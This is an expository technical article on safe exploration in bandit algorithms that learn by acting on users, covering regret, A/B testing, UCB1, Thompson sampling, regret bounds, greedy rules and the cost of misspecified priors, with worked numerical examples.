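# Safe exploration in deployed learning systems: regret, wrong models, and limits on what may be tried on users

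## What it means to learn by acting on users

Safe exploration is the study of how a system can learn by trying things on the people it serves while limiting the resulting losses and harm. These systems set prices, rank news stories, pick advertisements or time health reminders. They cannot predict at first how people will respond, so they learn by acting and recording what happens. The subject draws on statistics, machine learning and economics.

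Suppose a service can greet each visitor with one of two messages, each containing an offer. 5% of the people who see message A accept the offer and 6% of those who see message B do, but the service's operators don't know these rates. If they show each message to half of 100,000 visitors, they can expect 2,500 acceptances from A and 3,000 from B. That is 500 fewer than if they had shown everyone B, and they give up those 500 to find out which message works better. If they instead show everyone A and never try B, they can expect to lose 1,000 acceptances over the same number of visitors. They will keep losing one per hundred visitors for as long as they use only A, and nothing in their records will reveal the loss.

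The service could run a shorter test, showing each message to 500 people and then giving the winner to everybody else. The test itself loses only 5 acceptances, but with so few visitors luck will put A ahead about one time in four, and the service will then show the worse message to the remaining 99,000. On average this plan loses nearly 250 acceptances. With 5,000 visitors per message, the test loses 50, the wrong message wins in fewer than 2% of cases, and the average total loss is a little over 60. This larger test works well only because the gap between the messages is a full percentage point. If the rates were 5% and 5.1%, the same test would pick the wrong message about four times in ten. The right length depends on the gap, which the service is still trying to learn.

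### The basic terms

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) divides the problem into rounds. In each round, a visitor arrives and the system chooses an *action*, such as showing message B. (The literature also calls an action an "arm", after the lever of a slot machine, or one-armed bandit.) The system then observes a *reward*, which in this example is 1 if the visitor accepts and 0 otherwise. The goal is to maximize the total reward. Often the system also has information about the situation before it acts, called the *context*.

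| Setting | Action | Reward | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| News site | a headline to show | 1 for a click, 0 otherwise | the reader's location and demographics |
| Shop selling an app | a price | the price if the customer buys, 0 otherwise | the customer's device and location |
| Medical trial | a treatment | the patient's health outcome | the patient's age and condition |

The *response function*, which is unknown, gives the true average reward for each action in each context. For the two messages, it is two numbers, 0.05 and 0.06. For a shop that can charge any price, it is a curve, and it can be very complicated if the response also varies with the customer's age, location and device.

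A *bandit problem* is a repeated choice in which the system observes only the reward of the action it chose. If a visitor turns down message A, the system doesn't learn how that visitor would have responded to message B. Pricing reveals a little more, as Slivkins notes, because a customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower one. *Exploration* means choosing an action for the information it will provide, even though another looks better now. *Exploitation* means choosing the action that looks best on present evidence.

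*Regret* measures the price of ignorance. Write μ(a) for the average reward of action a, μ* for the largest of these averages, and a_t for the action chosen in round t. The *horizon* T is the number of rounds over which regret is counted. Then

$$R(T) = \mu^{*} \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

For the half-and-half plan, this gives 0.06 × 100,000 − 5,500 = 500, the same 500 lost acceptances as before. The formula uses average rewards, so a lucky run of visitors doesn't lower the regret. When there is context, the formula uses the best action for each context. Regret is *linear* if the service keeps losing a fixed amount per round, as it does when it splits its visitors evenly forever, and *sublinear* if the average loss per round goes to zero.

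Many systems represent their uncertainty as probabilities. The *prior* is the probabilities a system assigns to possible response functions before it sees any data, and the *posterior* is the probabilities it assigns afterwards. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each context. The *baseline policy* is the one already in use, whose performance the operator knows and finds acceptable. If a service has always shown message A, its baseline policy is to keep showing message A.

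### Why the action decides the data

A system that learns by acting on users has no fixed collection of data to rely on. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) contrasts systems whose own choices generate much of the data they later learn from with systems that learn passively from historical data. A program that learns to read handwriting from stored images learns passively, because its wrong guesses don't change the images.

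In one set of simulations, a system chooses among three actions that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The system is greedy: it always takes the action with the highest estimated success rate. All three estimates start at 50%. Suppose it tries the 70% action first and succeeds twice. The estimate for that action rises while the other two stay at 50%, so the system keeps choosing it. More data tend to entrench this choice, because they bring the estimate close to the true rate of 70%, which is still well above 50%. The system ends up with an accurate estimate for the action it uses, but averages 20 fewer successes per hundred rounds than it would with the best action.

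More data doesn't help a system learn about an action it has never taken. A service that has shown only message A to ten million people has learned nothing about how people respond to message B, and it has to show B to somebody to find out.

### Fixed tests and adaptive rules

The usual way to do this is an A/B test. The operator assigns visitors at random to the two versions, in shares fixed beforehand, and compares the results at the end. An adaptive rule instead changes the shares as results come in, so that a version that is doing badly gets fewer and fewer visitors. (Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds are the best-known rules of this kind.)

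Google Analytics (2013) reported simulations of its own adaptive tool with success rates of 5% and 4%, close to those of the two messages. The tool found the better page in 482 of 500 runs, about as often as the classical test did. On average, it saved about 172 days and 99 conversions per experiment. A conversion is a purchase, a sign-up or anything else the site owner counts as success.

Scott (2014), in *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy*, considered a much harder case, distinguishing a conversion rate of 0.1% from one of 0.11%. A fixed test with a 95% chance of detecting that difference needs about 4.5 million visitors and loses about 227 conversions. About two thirds of Scott's 100 simulated adaptive runs lost fewer than ten conversions, although 16 of the 100 ended with the wrong version. At 100 visits a day, the fixed test would take roughly 125 years, while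 29 of the adaptive runs finished within a year. The simulated visitors behaved exactly as the adaptive rule assumed, with constant conversion rates, so these figures are something like a best case.

Villar, Bowden and Wason compared bandit rules with fixed randomisation for clinical trials. They found that the adaptive rules put more patients on the better treatment but severely limited the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real difference. Both results occur because an adaptive rule soon stops using the losing treatment, which leaves few patients on it for comparison.

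Spotify gives another reason for leaving bandits out of Confidence, its product for running experiments. A bandit maximizes a single number, but a product decision has to balance several, since a change that raises engagement may lower revenue. Spotify sells Confidence and is explaining its own design, but the point is sound, because an adaptive rule moves visitors towards the options that score best on its reward before anyone has checked the other metrics.

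### From patients to web pages

The idea began in medicine. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933), Thompson argued that even "meagre" data may properly guide a decision that cannot wait for more. A doctor choosing between two drugs, for example, may have only a handful of results when the next patient needs treatment. According to Slivkins, the original application was designing "ethical" trials that would yield useful scientific data while minimizing harm to patients. Russo and colleagues report that academic researchers then largely ignored Thompson's method until recently, though several people rediscovered it independently.

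Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, stated the problem in a form that mathematicians could work on. A player has two coins of unknown bias and a fixed number of tosses, chooses which coin to toss each time, and earns a dollar for every head. The goal is to maximize the expected total, and Robbins stressed that the player never has to declare which coin is better.

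He first examined the rule of staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails. In the long run, it loses at most about 17 cents per toss compared with always using the better coin, while picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose as much as 50 cents. The improvement depends heavily on the coins, though. With the two messages, nearly every round ends in a refusal, so the rule would switch almost constantly and lose about 497 acceptances in 100,000 visitors, compared with 500 for the even split.

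Robbins then gave a rule whose average loss per toss goes to zero for any pair of coins. The player marks certain rounds in advance for coin A and others for coin B, with marked rounds becoming rarer over time. In every unmarked round, the player tosses whichever coin has the higher average so far. The marked rounds keep the player from getting stuck on the worse coin, and because they become rarer, the average loss they add per toss goes to zero. In modern terms, Robbins showed that sublinear regret is possible.

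Slivkins traces applications on the web to 2007, when researchers began studying ad placement. Work on web search and news followed over the next few years. Russo and colleagues report that by 2017, companies including Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe had used Thompson's method. Scott explains its appeal in economic terms. In farming or manufacturing, an experiment is expensive because it uses up plots of land or items from the production line. An online service experiments on customers who would have come anyway, so nearly all of the loss is the worse service that some of them get.

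### How the model can be wrong

A system that learns from a few thousand people has to make assumptions about how people respond, and those assumptions can fail in different places.

The *prior* can be wrong. Russo and colleagues describe an advertiser who builds a prior from the click rates of past advertisements, and that prior all but rules out rates above 5%. If the service with the two messages started with the same prior, message B's true rate of 6% would look nearly impossible. But the prior has only about as much weight as data from 100 earlier visitors, one of whom accepted. After 1,000 people have seen B, the system's estimate will typically be near 5.5%, and after 10,000 it will be near 5.95%. The wrong prior therefore mostly just delays learning, provided that the system keeps showing B often enough to correct its estimate.

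The *noise assumptions* can be wrong. Noise is the scatter of individual rewards around their average, and the convenient assumption is that each visitor's scatter is independent of the next one's. If a news story puts all of Tuesday's visitors in a generous mood, a thousand of them are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent visitors, and a system that treats them as independent becomes confident too soon. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter learning the best route through a road network where shared causes, such as the weather, slowed many roads on the same day. A system that treated the delays as independent did substantially worse than one that allowed for the connection.

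The *set of response functions* can be wrong because it excludes the true one. The model is then *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters is right. (Russo and colleagues, among others, also use "misspecified" for a bad prior.) Scott gives an example with two versions of a web site. Version A is slightly better on weekdays, when people browse, and version B is much better at weekends, when they buy. A model with one fixed success rate per version cannot represent this pattern. On a busy site, a system using that model may settle on A before the first Saturday, and an adaptive rule is more likely to do this than a fixed test because it tends to finish sooner. More weeks of data would not fully solve the problem, because the system would still eventually choose one version for the whole week. The best policy is to show A on weekdays and B at weekends, which the system can learn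 only if someone adds the day of the week to the model.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. For example, one could describe the weekend effect as noise shared by all visitors on a given day. In practice, it helps to ask whether more data of the same kind would correct the error.

### What "safe" can mean

People who call exploration safe may be promising quite different things.

One promise is that *total reward stays above a floor*, usually some fraction of what the baseline policy would have earned. Suppose the service must keep at least 95% of the acceptances that message A would bring. Over 10,000 visitors, A would bring 500, so the service may lose at most 25. If only 1% of people accept a new message C, the service loses 0.04 acceptances on average each time it shows C instead of A, so it can show C to up to 625 people. The floor limits the operator's total loss but doesn't protect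 any of those 625 people individually.

A stricter promise is that *each action respects a limit*. The limit may apply to something other than reward, such as price or dose, or it may set a minimum reward. Russo and colleagues describe a version in which the system may take only actions whose expected reward reaches a set level. An action that starts outside the permitted set can enter later if trials of similar actions raise the system's estimate of it. With a minimum of 4.75%, nobody would see message C, provided the system estimated its acceptance rate correctly. The expected reward comes from the system's own model, so an overoptimistic prior will let a bad action through.

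The remaining promise is that *no irreparable harm occurs*. Regret and a floor on the total both allow later gains to offset losses. That is reasonable when the next round offers the same choices as the last, but not when a patient stops taking a medicine after an alarming reminder and has a stroke. Suppose 7% of people act on a health message, but it leads one reader in 100,000 to that outcome. The message would still beat both A and B on average reward and raise the running total, so it would pass any test based only on those two figures.

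## How Thompson sampling and confidence bounds choose what to try

A floor on total reward, or a limit on each action, restricts what a rule can choose. The common rules differ mainly in how they treat an action with little data. Suppose the service with the two messages has had 25 visitors. It showed message A to 20 of them, and 3 accepted. It showed message B to the other 5, and none accepted. The service must now choose which message to show visitor 26.

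### One round by hand

Suppose the service started with a uniform prior, under which every acceptance rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible. The posterior for each message is then a *Beta distribution*, a curve over possible rates with two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α+β). Both parameters start at 1, each acceptance adds 1 to α, and each refusal adds 1 to β. Message A now has Beta(4, 18), with a mean of 18.2%, and B has Beta(1, 6), with a mean of 14.3%.

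A greedy rule shows visitor 26 message A, which has the higher estimate. If the rule compares raw averages, it will never show B again, because A's average will stay above zero and B's will stay at zero. If it compares posterior means, seven refusals in a row would bring A's mean down to 4/29, just under B's 1/7, and the rule would try B again. Neither version accounts for how little the service knows about B. A message with a true rate of 6% is refused in all of its first five showings 73% of the time, so B's bad start is weak evidence against it.

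The *ε-greedy* rule picks an action at random in a small share ε of rounds and makes the greedy choice in the rest. With ε = 10%, visitor 26 sees B with probability 5%, since half of the random picks land on A. The random picks don't depend on the data. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has had 600 successes in 1,000 tries with one action, 400 in 1,000 with a second, and 2 in 5 with a third. ε-greedy experiments with the second action as often as the third, even though the second has almost no chance of being the best and the third has a fair chance, and it wastes more picks when there are more actions like the second.

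An upper confidence bound rule adds a margin of error to each average and takes the action with the highest total. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the version that most textbooks use, UCB1. It scores action a as

$$\bar{x}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where x̄_a is the average reward so far, n_a is the number of times the system has taken the action, and t is the number of rounds so far. Message A scores 0.15 + 0.57 = 0.72 and B scores 0 + 1.13 = 1.13, so visitor 26 sees B for certain. No acceptance rate can be 113%, of course. The margin is loose because it has to hold for any rewards between 0 and 1. If B keeps failing, its margin shrinks, and after eight more refusals the scores are 0.733 for B and 0.741 for A, so the rule goes back to A. It never drops B for good, because ln t keeps growing and slowly lifts the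 score of an action that the rule neglects.

Thompson sampling draws one plausible rate for each message from its posterior and shows the message with the higher draw. B's draw exceeds a given rate x with probability (1−x)⁶. Averaging this over A's posterior gives the chance that B wins:

$$P(\theta_B > \theta_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta_A)^6\right] = \frac{21\cdot 20\cdot 19\cdot 18}{27\cdot 26\cdot 25\cdot 24} \approx 0.34$$

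This is also the posterior probability that B is the better message, which is why some authors call the method *probability matching*. The system doesn't have to calculate this probability, because comparing the two draws produces the right odds. Each draw is a plausible acceptance rate, though Russo and colleagues warn that it is commonly misread as a simulated visitor who accepts or refuses.

| Rule | What it compares (A against B) | Chance that visitor 26 sees B |
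|---|---|---|
| Greedy | posterior means, 18.2% against 14.3% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, ε = 10% | the same, with random picks in a tenth of rounds | 5% |
| UCB1 | average plus margin, 0.72 against 1.13 | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | one random draw from each posterior | 34% |

Suppose visitors keep refusing B while A's record stays the same. B's share under Thompson sampling falls to 17% after 10 showings without an acceptance, 5% after 20, 0.6% after 50 and 0.07% after 100. If instead the sixth visitor to see B accepts, its share rises to 63%. Thompson sampling makes these adjustments without a preset schedule. In the example with 600, 400 and 2 successes, it picks the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so almost all of its exploration goes to the third action, which might turn out to be best.

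Neither UCB1 nor Thompson sampling is the solution to an optimization problem. In principle, the service could compute the best plan for all future rounds by working backwards from the last one, a method called dynamic programming. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, note that this takes too much computation for most practical problems. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that earlier theory never made clear what Thompson sampling optimizes, and uses dynamic programming to look for an answer.

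### Adding what the service knows about the visitor

With context, the system tries to find the best message for each particular visitor, and Thompson sampling extends directly to this problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the context and the history so far. To do this, the system draws one complete response function from its posterior and takes the action with the highest value under that function for the current visitor.

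The service could keep separate counts for every kind of visitor, but ten age bands, five regions and two devices would already make 100 separate experiments. A linear model shares information between them. It describes each visitor by a list x of d numbers, called features, and assumes that the average reward is xᵀθ, a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights θ. The linear version of UCB scores an action as

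$$x^{\top}\hat{\theta} + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}V^{-1}x}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s} x_s x_s^{\top}$$

The first term is the predicted reward. V is a running tally of the features seen so far, with a small starting amount λ that keeps early estimates stable. The square root measures how poorly those features cover the current visitor, and α sets its weight.

Suppose λ = 1 and one message has two features, a constant 1 and an age score that is −1 for younger visitors, 0 for those in between and +1 for older ones. After the service has shown the message to nine younger visitors, the square root has fallen from 1.41 to 0.32 for a younger visitor and from 1 to 0.73 for someone in between, but it is still 1.41 for an older visitor. The rule therefore adds a much larger bonus when the next visitor is older, and is more likely to try the message on them.

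Linear-Gaussian Thompson sampling, described by Russo and Van Roy, uses the same information. The posterior for the weights θ is a normal distribution. The system draws one set of weights from it, picks the action with the highest predicted reward under those weights, and uses the result to update the mean and covariance. When past data cover a visitor poorly, the predicted rewards vary widely from draw to draw, which leads the system to try different actions.

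A shared model matters most when there are too many actions to try each one. Russo and colleagues also ran their commuter simulation with independent delays, on a network with 184,756 possible routes. Thompson sampling draws a plausible travel time for each road, uses a standard algorithm to find the shortest route under those times, and learns about every road on the route it takes. It soon performed nearly as well as a commuter who knew all the travel times. ε-greedy learned far more slowly, because a route picked at random is usually a poor one to learn from.

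Linear models are often too simple. According to *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026), choosing by the upper bound may fail to reach sublinear regret with more general classes of response functions. Their method divides the rounds into epochs and begins each one by fitting an ordinary regression to the data from the previous epoch. For each visitor, it then computes probabilities over the actions that balance high predicted reward against collecting data that will make the next fit accurate. The number of fits grows only with the logarithm of T. If each epoch is twice as long as the last, a million rounds require about 20 fits.

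### The least that learning can cost

How low can regret go? Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, answered this for the case without context. They considered any rule that does reasonably well on every problem in a given family, meaning that its regret always grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds. (Without that condition, the rule "always show B" would win whenever B happened to be best.) For large T, such a rule must take each inferior action a at least about

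$$\frac{\ln T}{I(a, *)}$$

times. Here I(a, *) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the rewards of action a and those of the best action. It measures how much evidence one observation of a provides, on average, that a isn't as good as the best action.

The proof compares the true world, where message A is worse than B, with a second world where A is slightly better than B and everything else is the same. A good rule has to show A nearly all the time in the second world, which differs from the true one only in A's results. After m showings of A, the data are typically about e^(mI) times more likely in the true world than in the second. If that factor is much smaller than T, a rule that neglects A in the true world is too likely to neglect it in the second world too, where the regret would be proportional to T. So mI has to reach about ln T.

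For normally distributed rewards with variance σ² and a gap of Δ between the two averages, I equals Δ²/(2σ²). With unit variance, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the rule must take the worse action about 2,763 times. Each time reduces expected reward by 0.1, so the regret is (2/0.1) · ln(10⁶), or about 276. A gap of 0.2 would halve the regret to 138, because each mistake loses twice as much reward but the system needs only a quarter as many to detect the difference.

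The same formula gives a loss of about 123 acceptances over 100,000 visitors for the messages with rates of 5% and 6%, roughly double the loss from the fixed test with 5,000 visitors per message. The two figures are consistent because the formula describes the limit of very long horizons and applies to rules that must work for any pair of rates, whereas the operator who chose 5,000 visitors knew that the gap was a full percentage point. The formula is a better guide to how exploration should decrease over time than to the total loss in this example. A rule that just meets the bound shows A to about 1% of visitors around the 100,000th visitor and to about 0.1% around the millionth.

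All of this takes the gap as fixed while T grows. The worst case instead uses whichever gap causes the most regret at a given T. With K actions, each gets T/K rounds on average, which is enough to detect gaps down to about √(K/T). A much smaller gap goes undetected but adds little regret, and a much larger one is detected early. The worst gap is therefore about √(K/T), and losing that much in each of T rounds gives a total regret of about √(KT). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives this as the order of regret that no rule can beat in the worst case. UCB matches it up to a logarithmic factor, which a refinement called MOSS removes. If exploration ignores the data, as in ε-greedy, regret is of order T^(2/3) instead. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants and K, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

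### What the rules guarantee

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 keeps regret logarithmic after any number of rounds, where Lai and Robbins had shown this only in the limit. Suppose UCB1 shows the worse message A in some round. Then at least one of the following must hold:

- B's average is below its true rate by more than its margin.
- A's average is above its true rate by more than its margin.
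- A's margin is still wider than half the gap.

The margins make the first two so unlikely that together they add only a small constant to the expected number of mistakes. The last is impossible once A has been shown 8 ln T/Δ² times. Multiplying the number of mistakes by the gap Δ gives a regret of at most about 8 ln T/Δ.

For the two messages and 100,000 visitors, the bound is about 9,200 lost acceptances. Showing A to everybody would lose only 1,000, so the bound is uninformative until there are about 1.1 million visitors. UCB1 may well do much better than its bound. Auer and colleagues got clearly better results in simulations from a variant that replaces the 2 in the margin with an upper estimate of the reward's variance, capped at 1/4. That should help with rare events such as acceptances, since a message with a 5% rate has a variance of less than 0.05. They could not prove a regret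 bound for this variant.

They also observed that ε-greedy with a constant ε has linear regret. With ε = 10%, the service loses 50 acceptances per 100,000 visitors to random picks for as long as it runs. Shrinking ε in proportion to 1/t makes the regret logarithmic, but the right rate depends on a lower bound for the gap, which the operator usually doesn't know. This decreasing ε-greedy rule beat the others in most of their simulations when it was optimally tuned, but its performance worsened quickly when the tuning was poor.

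Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, reduces the proofs for a family of UCB rules to one condition. With high probability, every action's observed average must stay within its margin of the true average throughout, and the margins must shrink at the usual rate of one over the square root of the number of observations. The best action's upper bound then never drops below its true average. Once the system has tried an inferior action often enough, that action's upper bound falls below the best action's true average, and the rule can no longer choose it.

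This simplicity makes the bound looser. For the Gaussian example with a gap of 0.1, Krishnamurthy's constants allow about 186,000 uses of the worse action, while the Lai–Robbins formula gives a minimum of about 2,800. One step of the proof also assumes that the best action's observed average is always close to its true value, which the condition doesn't ensure while that action has few observations. The conclusion still holds because it depends only on the best action's upper bound being valid.

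For Thompson sampling, Russo and Van Roy found an argument that doesn't use margins at all. They define the *information ratio* of a round as

$$\Gamma_t = \frac{(\text{expected regret in round } t)^2}{\text{information gained in round } t \text{ about which action is best}}$$

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) reads this as roughly the cost per bit of learning the best action. If the ratio is small, the system can lose a lot in a round only when it also expects to learn a lot. The uncertainty about the best action is its *entropy*, H, which is 0 when the system is certain and ln K when all K actions are equally likely to be best. The system can't gain more information than there is uncertainty to remove, so the information gained over all rounds adds up to at most H. Summing the regret over T rounds with a standard inequality then gives

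$$\text{expected regret} \le \sqrt{\bar{\Gamma}\, H\, T}$$

where Γ̄ is the largest value that the ratio can take. For K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, Γ̄ is at most K/2.

With 100,000 visitors and two messages that are equally likely to be best, the bound on expected loss is 263 acceptances. If earlier campaigns make the service 95% sure of one message, the bound drops to 141, whereas the UCB1 bound doesn't account for such prior knowledge. The expected loss is an average over all the pairs of acceptance rates that the prior allows, weighted by their plausibility under the prior, so the loss for one particular pair may be higher. This distinction matters less over very long horizons. Lai, in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, showed that certain upper-confidence rules are asymptotically optimal both on average over a prior and for each fixed set of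 true rates.

In a linear model with d features per action, Γ̄ is at most d/2, however many actions there are. Suppose a site chooses among 1,000 articles described by 10 features over a million rounds. The general regret bound is about 59,000, and the linear one is about 5,900. The linear bound is lower because, under the linear model, each click on one article is also evidence about similar ones.

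The entropy of the best action becomes infinite when the actions form a continuum, such as all prices between $1 and $10. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) sharpened the argument to obtain a near-optimal bound for linear models. Its result for logistic models, the usual choice for yes-or-no rewards such as clicks and purchases, relied on a conjecture supported only by computations. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) replaces the entropy of the best action with the entropy of the model's parameters rounded to a grid, which stays finite.

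When the features also change with every visitor, the standard worst-case bound on regret is of order d√T. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, credit it to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. The bound holds even if visitors arrive in the worst possible order. Regret of order log T is possible if visitors are drawn independently from one population and the actions are almost equally good for only a small share of them.

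### When users are varied enough for greedy choice

Bastani and colleagues asked whether a system could do without deliberate exploration. It may be unethical to give a patient a treatment other than the one that looks best for them, and an inappropriate advertisement may lose a customer permanently. A greedy rule avoids both risks, but as the two-message example shows, it can keep choosing the worse option.

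Differences among users can get it unstuck. If the current estimates favor A for some visitors and B for others, a greedy rule shows both messages and keeps learning about both. Bastani and colleagues turned this into a condition called *covariate diversity*. For some λ₀ > 0 and every direction u,

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0$$

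Here X is the list of a random visitor's features and u is the difference between the estimated weights of the two messages, so Xᵀu ≥ 0 picks out the visitors for whom one message looks better. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much these visitors vary in the direction where they vary least. The condition means that, however wrong the current estimates are, each message still goes to a reasonable share of visitors, and those visitors differ in every way the model takes into account.

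Under this condition, with two actions and linear rewards, the greedy rule has regret of order log T, which no other rule can improve on by more than a constant factor. The constant in the bound grows with 1/λ₀², so halving the diversity quadruples the bound. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) compares rules on the same problem and finds that, under diversity conditions, the greedy rule almost matches the best Bayesian regret rate of any algorithm.

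The condition is stricter than it looks, because it rules out an intercept, a constant feature equal to 1 for everybody that lets one message be more appealing overall. With an intercept, the estimates can favor A for every visitor, and the system then stops showing B. Without one, a visitor whose features are all zero must respond equally well to both messages, which is rarely plausible. The two messages with no context are the extreme case, since the intercept is the entire model. Having more than two actions causes a similar problem, because the estimates may not rank an action best for any visitor, and it is then never tried again.

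When the condition fails, the greedy rule may still succeed. Bastani and colleagues show that this is more likely with less noise, fewer actions and more random trials at the start. But because the rule has a fixed chance of getting stuck, its average regret grows linearly. Their remedy, Greedy-First, begins greedily and keeps checking whether the data on each action are varied enough for the estimates to converge. If they aren't, it switches to a rule that explores. An action that is worse for everybody always triggers the switch eventually, because a successful greedy rule stops collecting data on it.

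Some empirical evidence also supports greedy choice. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. Greedy choice is therefore a serious option for a service with rich data on its users, but a poor one for a service that chooses between two messages and knows nothing about their readers.

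### What the guarantees assume

All of these results assume that the model class contains the true reward function. For UCB1 with a short list of actions and no context, this means little more than assuming a fixed average reward for each action. The assumption is much stronger for a linear model, where the average reward must be a weighted sum of the chosen features. Qin and Zhang's main results allow far more flexible models but still assume that the regression can represent the true response function.

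The regret bounds also require some knowledge of the noise. UCB1 requires rewards between 0 and 1, and the Gaussian example assumes the variance is known. If the true standard deviation is twice what the system assumes, each observation provides only a quarter of the information the system expects, and it stops exploring too early. Auer and colleagues proposed a version for normal rewards with unknown variance, but their proof relies on two conjectures that they could check only numerically. The bounds also limit only average regret, so a rule that satisfies them may still have a small chance of an enormous loss.

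Analyses usually assume that rounds are independent and the response function stays the same. Auer and colleagues assume slightly less, requiring only that the next reward from an action has the same expected value whatever has happened so far. A news story that makes a whole day's visitors generous breaks even this weaker condition. If the best action changes, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) shows that a version of Russo and Van Roy's bound still holds, with the *entropy rate* of the best action in place of its entropy. The entropy rate is the amount of new uncertainty per round about which action is best. It goes to zero over time if the best action is fixed, but not if the best action keeps changing unpredictably, in which case the bound allows a constant loss per round.

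Finally, the proofs assume that the system faces the same actions and the same possible rewards in every round, whatever it did before. They therefore don't cover mistakes it can't recover from, such as driving a customer away for good or injuring a patient.

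## When the prior or the noise model is wrong

Thompson sampling starts from a prior, and nearly every rule relies on an assumption about how noisy rewards are. Operators usually have to guess both. Even when the model can represent the true response function, a bad guess can make the system stop trying the best action too early, and it then collects very little of the data that would correct the guess.

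### What a wrong prior can cost

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies how much reward Thompson sampling loses when its prior is slightly wrong. The true prior is the distribution that new problems come from. For a news site that gets new readers every day, it is the way tastes vary across readers. The paper measures the error by *total-variation distance*, ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to the same event. If the site's prior gives a 10% chance that a new reader prefers sport, the true chance is 10.1%, and the two priors differ by no more than that on any other event, then ε is 0.001.

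When average rewards lie between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

$$2H^2\varepsilon$$

less over H rounds than it would with the true prior. (H is the horizon here, not entropy.)

H is squared because the wrong prior can change the system's choice in any of the H rounds, and one changed choice can affect rewards in up to H rounds. This can be shown by comparing two copies of the system, one with each prior. In any round, the probability that they choose differently is at most the distance between their posteriors. An unusual run of rewards can make that distance large, but its average over all possible outcomes is at most 2ε. The probability that the copies ever choose differently in H rounds is therefore at most 2Hε. Once they do, the copy with the wrong prior can lose at most one unit per round, or H in total.

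With ε = 0.001 and 50 rounds, the bound is 5 units, when the most the system can lose is 50. With 1,000 rounds, the bound is 2,000 units, which is uninformative because the system can't lose more than 1,000. The bound stops being useful at 500 rounds.

Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that the general bound can't be improved except in its constant. Some pairs of priors produce a loss of about H²ε/2, or 1.25 units in the 50-round example. A system would lose this much if it had a chance ε of going wrong in each round and every mistake ruined all the remaining rounds. The proof applies only when there are far more actions than rounds and ε is much smaller than 1/H, so it doesn't show that a service with two messages could lose this much.

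The upper bound relies on Thompson sampling being smooth, meaning that a small change in the posterior only slightly changes the probability of choosing each action. A rule without this property might always take a certain action if the prior gives it any chance of being best. A tiny change in the prior could then change every choice.

A service with many users can estimate the prior from data on earlier users. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated this with six actions and ten rounds per user, where the rewards of some actions tended to be high or low together. After exploring with 5,000 users, a system that estimated both the average rewards and these correlations performed nearly as well as one with the true prior, not counting the reward lost during that exploration. A system that estimated only the averages did much worse. In their theory, halving ε takes about four times as many users.

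### A good action that the system almost never tries

A prior can do more damage when it gives almost no probability to the truth. Suppose the service knows that 5% of visitors accept message A and is considering a new message, D. Either 10% of visitors will accept D, or D will put people off and only 1% will accept it. The true rate is 10%, but the service's prior gives that rate a probability of one in a million.

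Thompson sampling shows D only when it draws the 10% case, so on average it takes a million visitors before anyone sees D. There is about a 90% chance that none of 100,000 visitors sees it, in which case the service loses 5,000 acceptances. Even if one did see it, that first showing would help very little. Nine times out of ten the visitor would refuse, which lowers the probability of the 10% case, and an acceptance would raise it only to about one in 100,000.

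The regret bound for Thompson sampling doesn't reveal this problem, because it averages over the prior. Under the service's prior, the expected loss from ignoring D is only 0.005 acceptances. UCB1 has no prior and starts by trying every action once, so it would avoid this particular mistake.

Ignoring actions that are unlikely to be best is often sensible. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, point out that if the prior is right and an action has less than a 1/T chance of being best, Thompson sampling tries it less than once, on average, in T rounds. This spares a news site from testing thousands of articles with little chance of being best. But if the prior wrongly rates a good action as this unlikely, the system collects no data on it, and the error persists.

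The usual reply, that a prior needs only a "grain of truth", is correct for very long horizons. If the prior gives the true response function any positive probability, however small, a Bayesian system should eventually find the best policy. The service's prior contains a grain of truth about D, so with a billion visitors the system would very probably discover how good D is, but with 100,000 the grain is far too small to matter. Simchowitz and colleagues make the same objection for a news site, which may have only a few chances to recommend something before the reader leaves.

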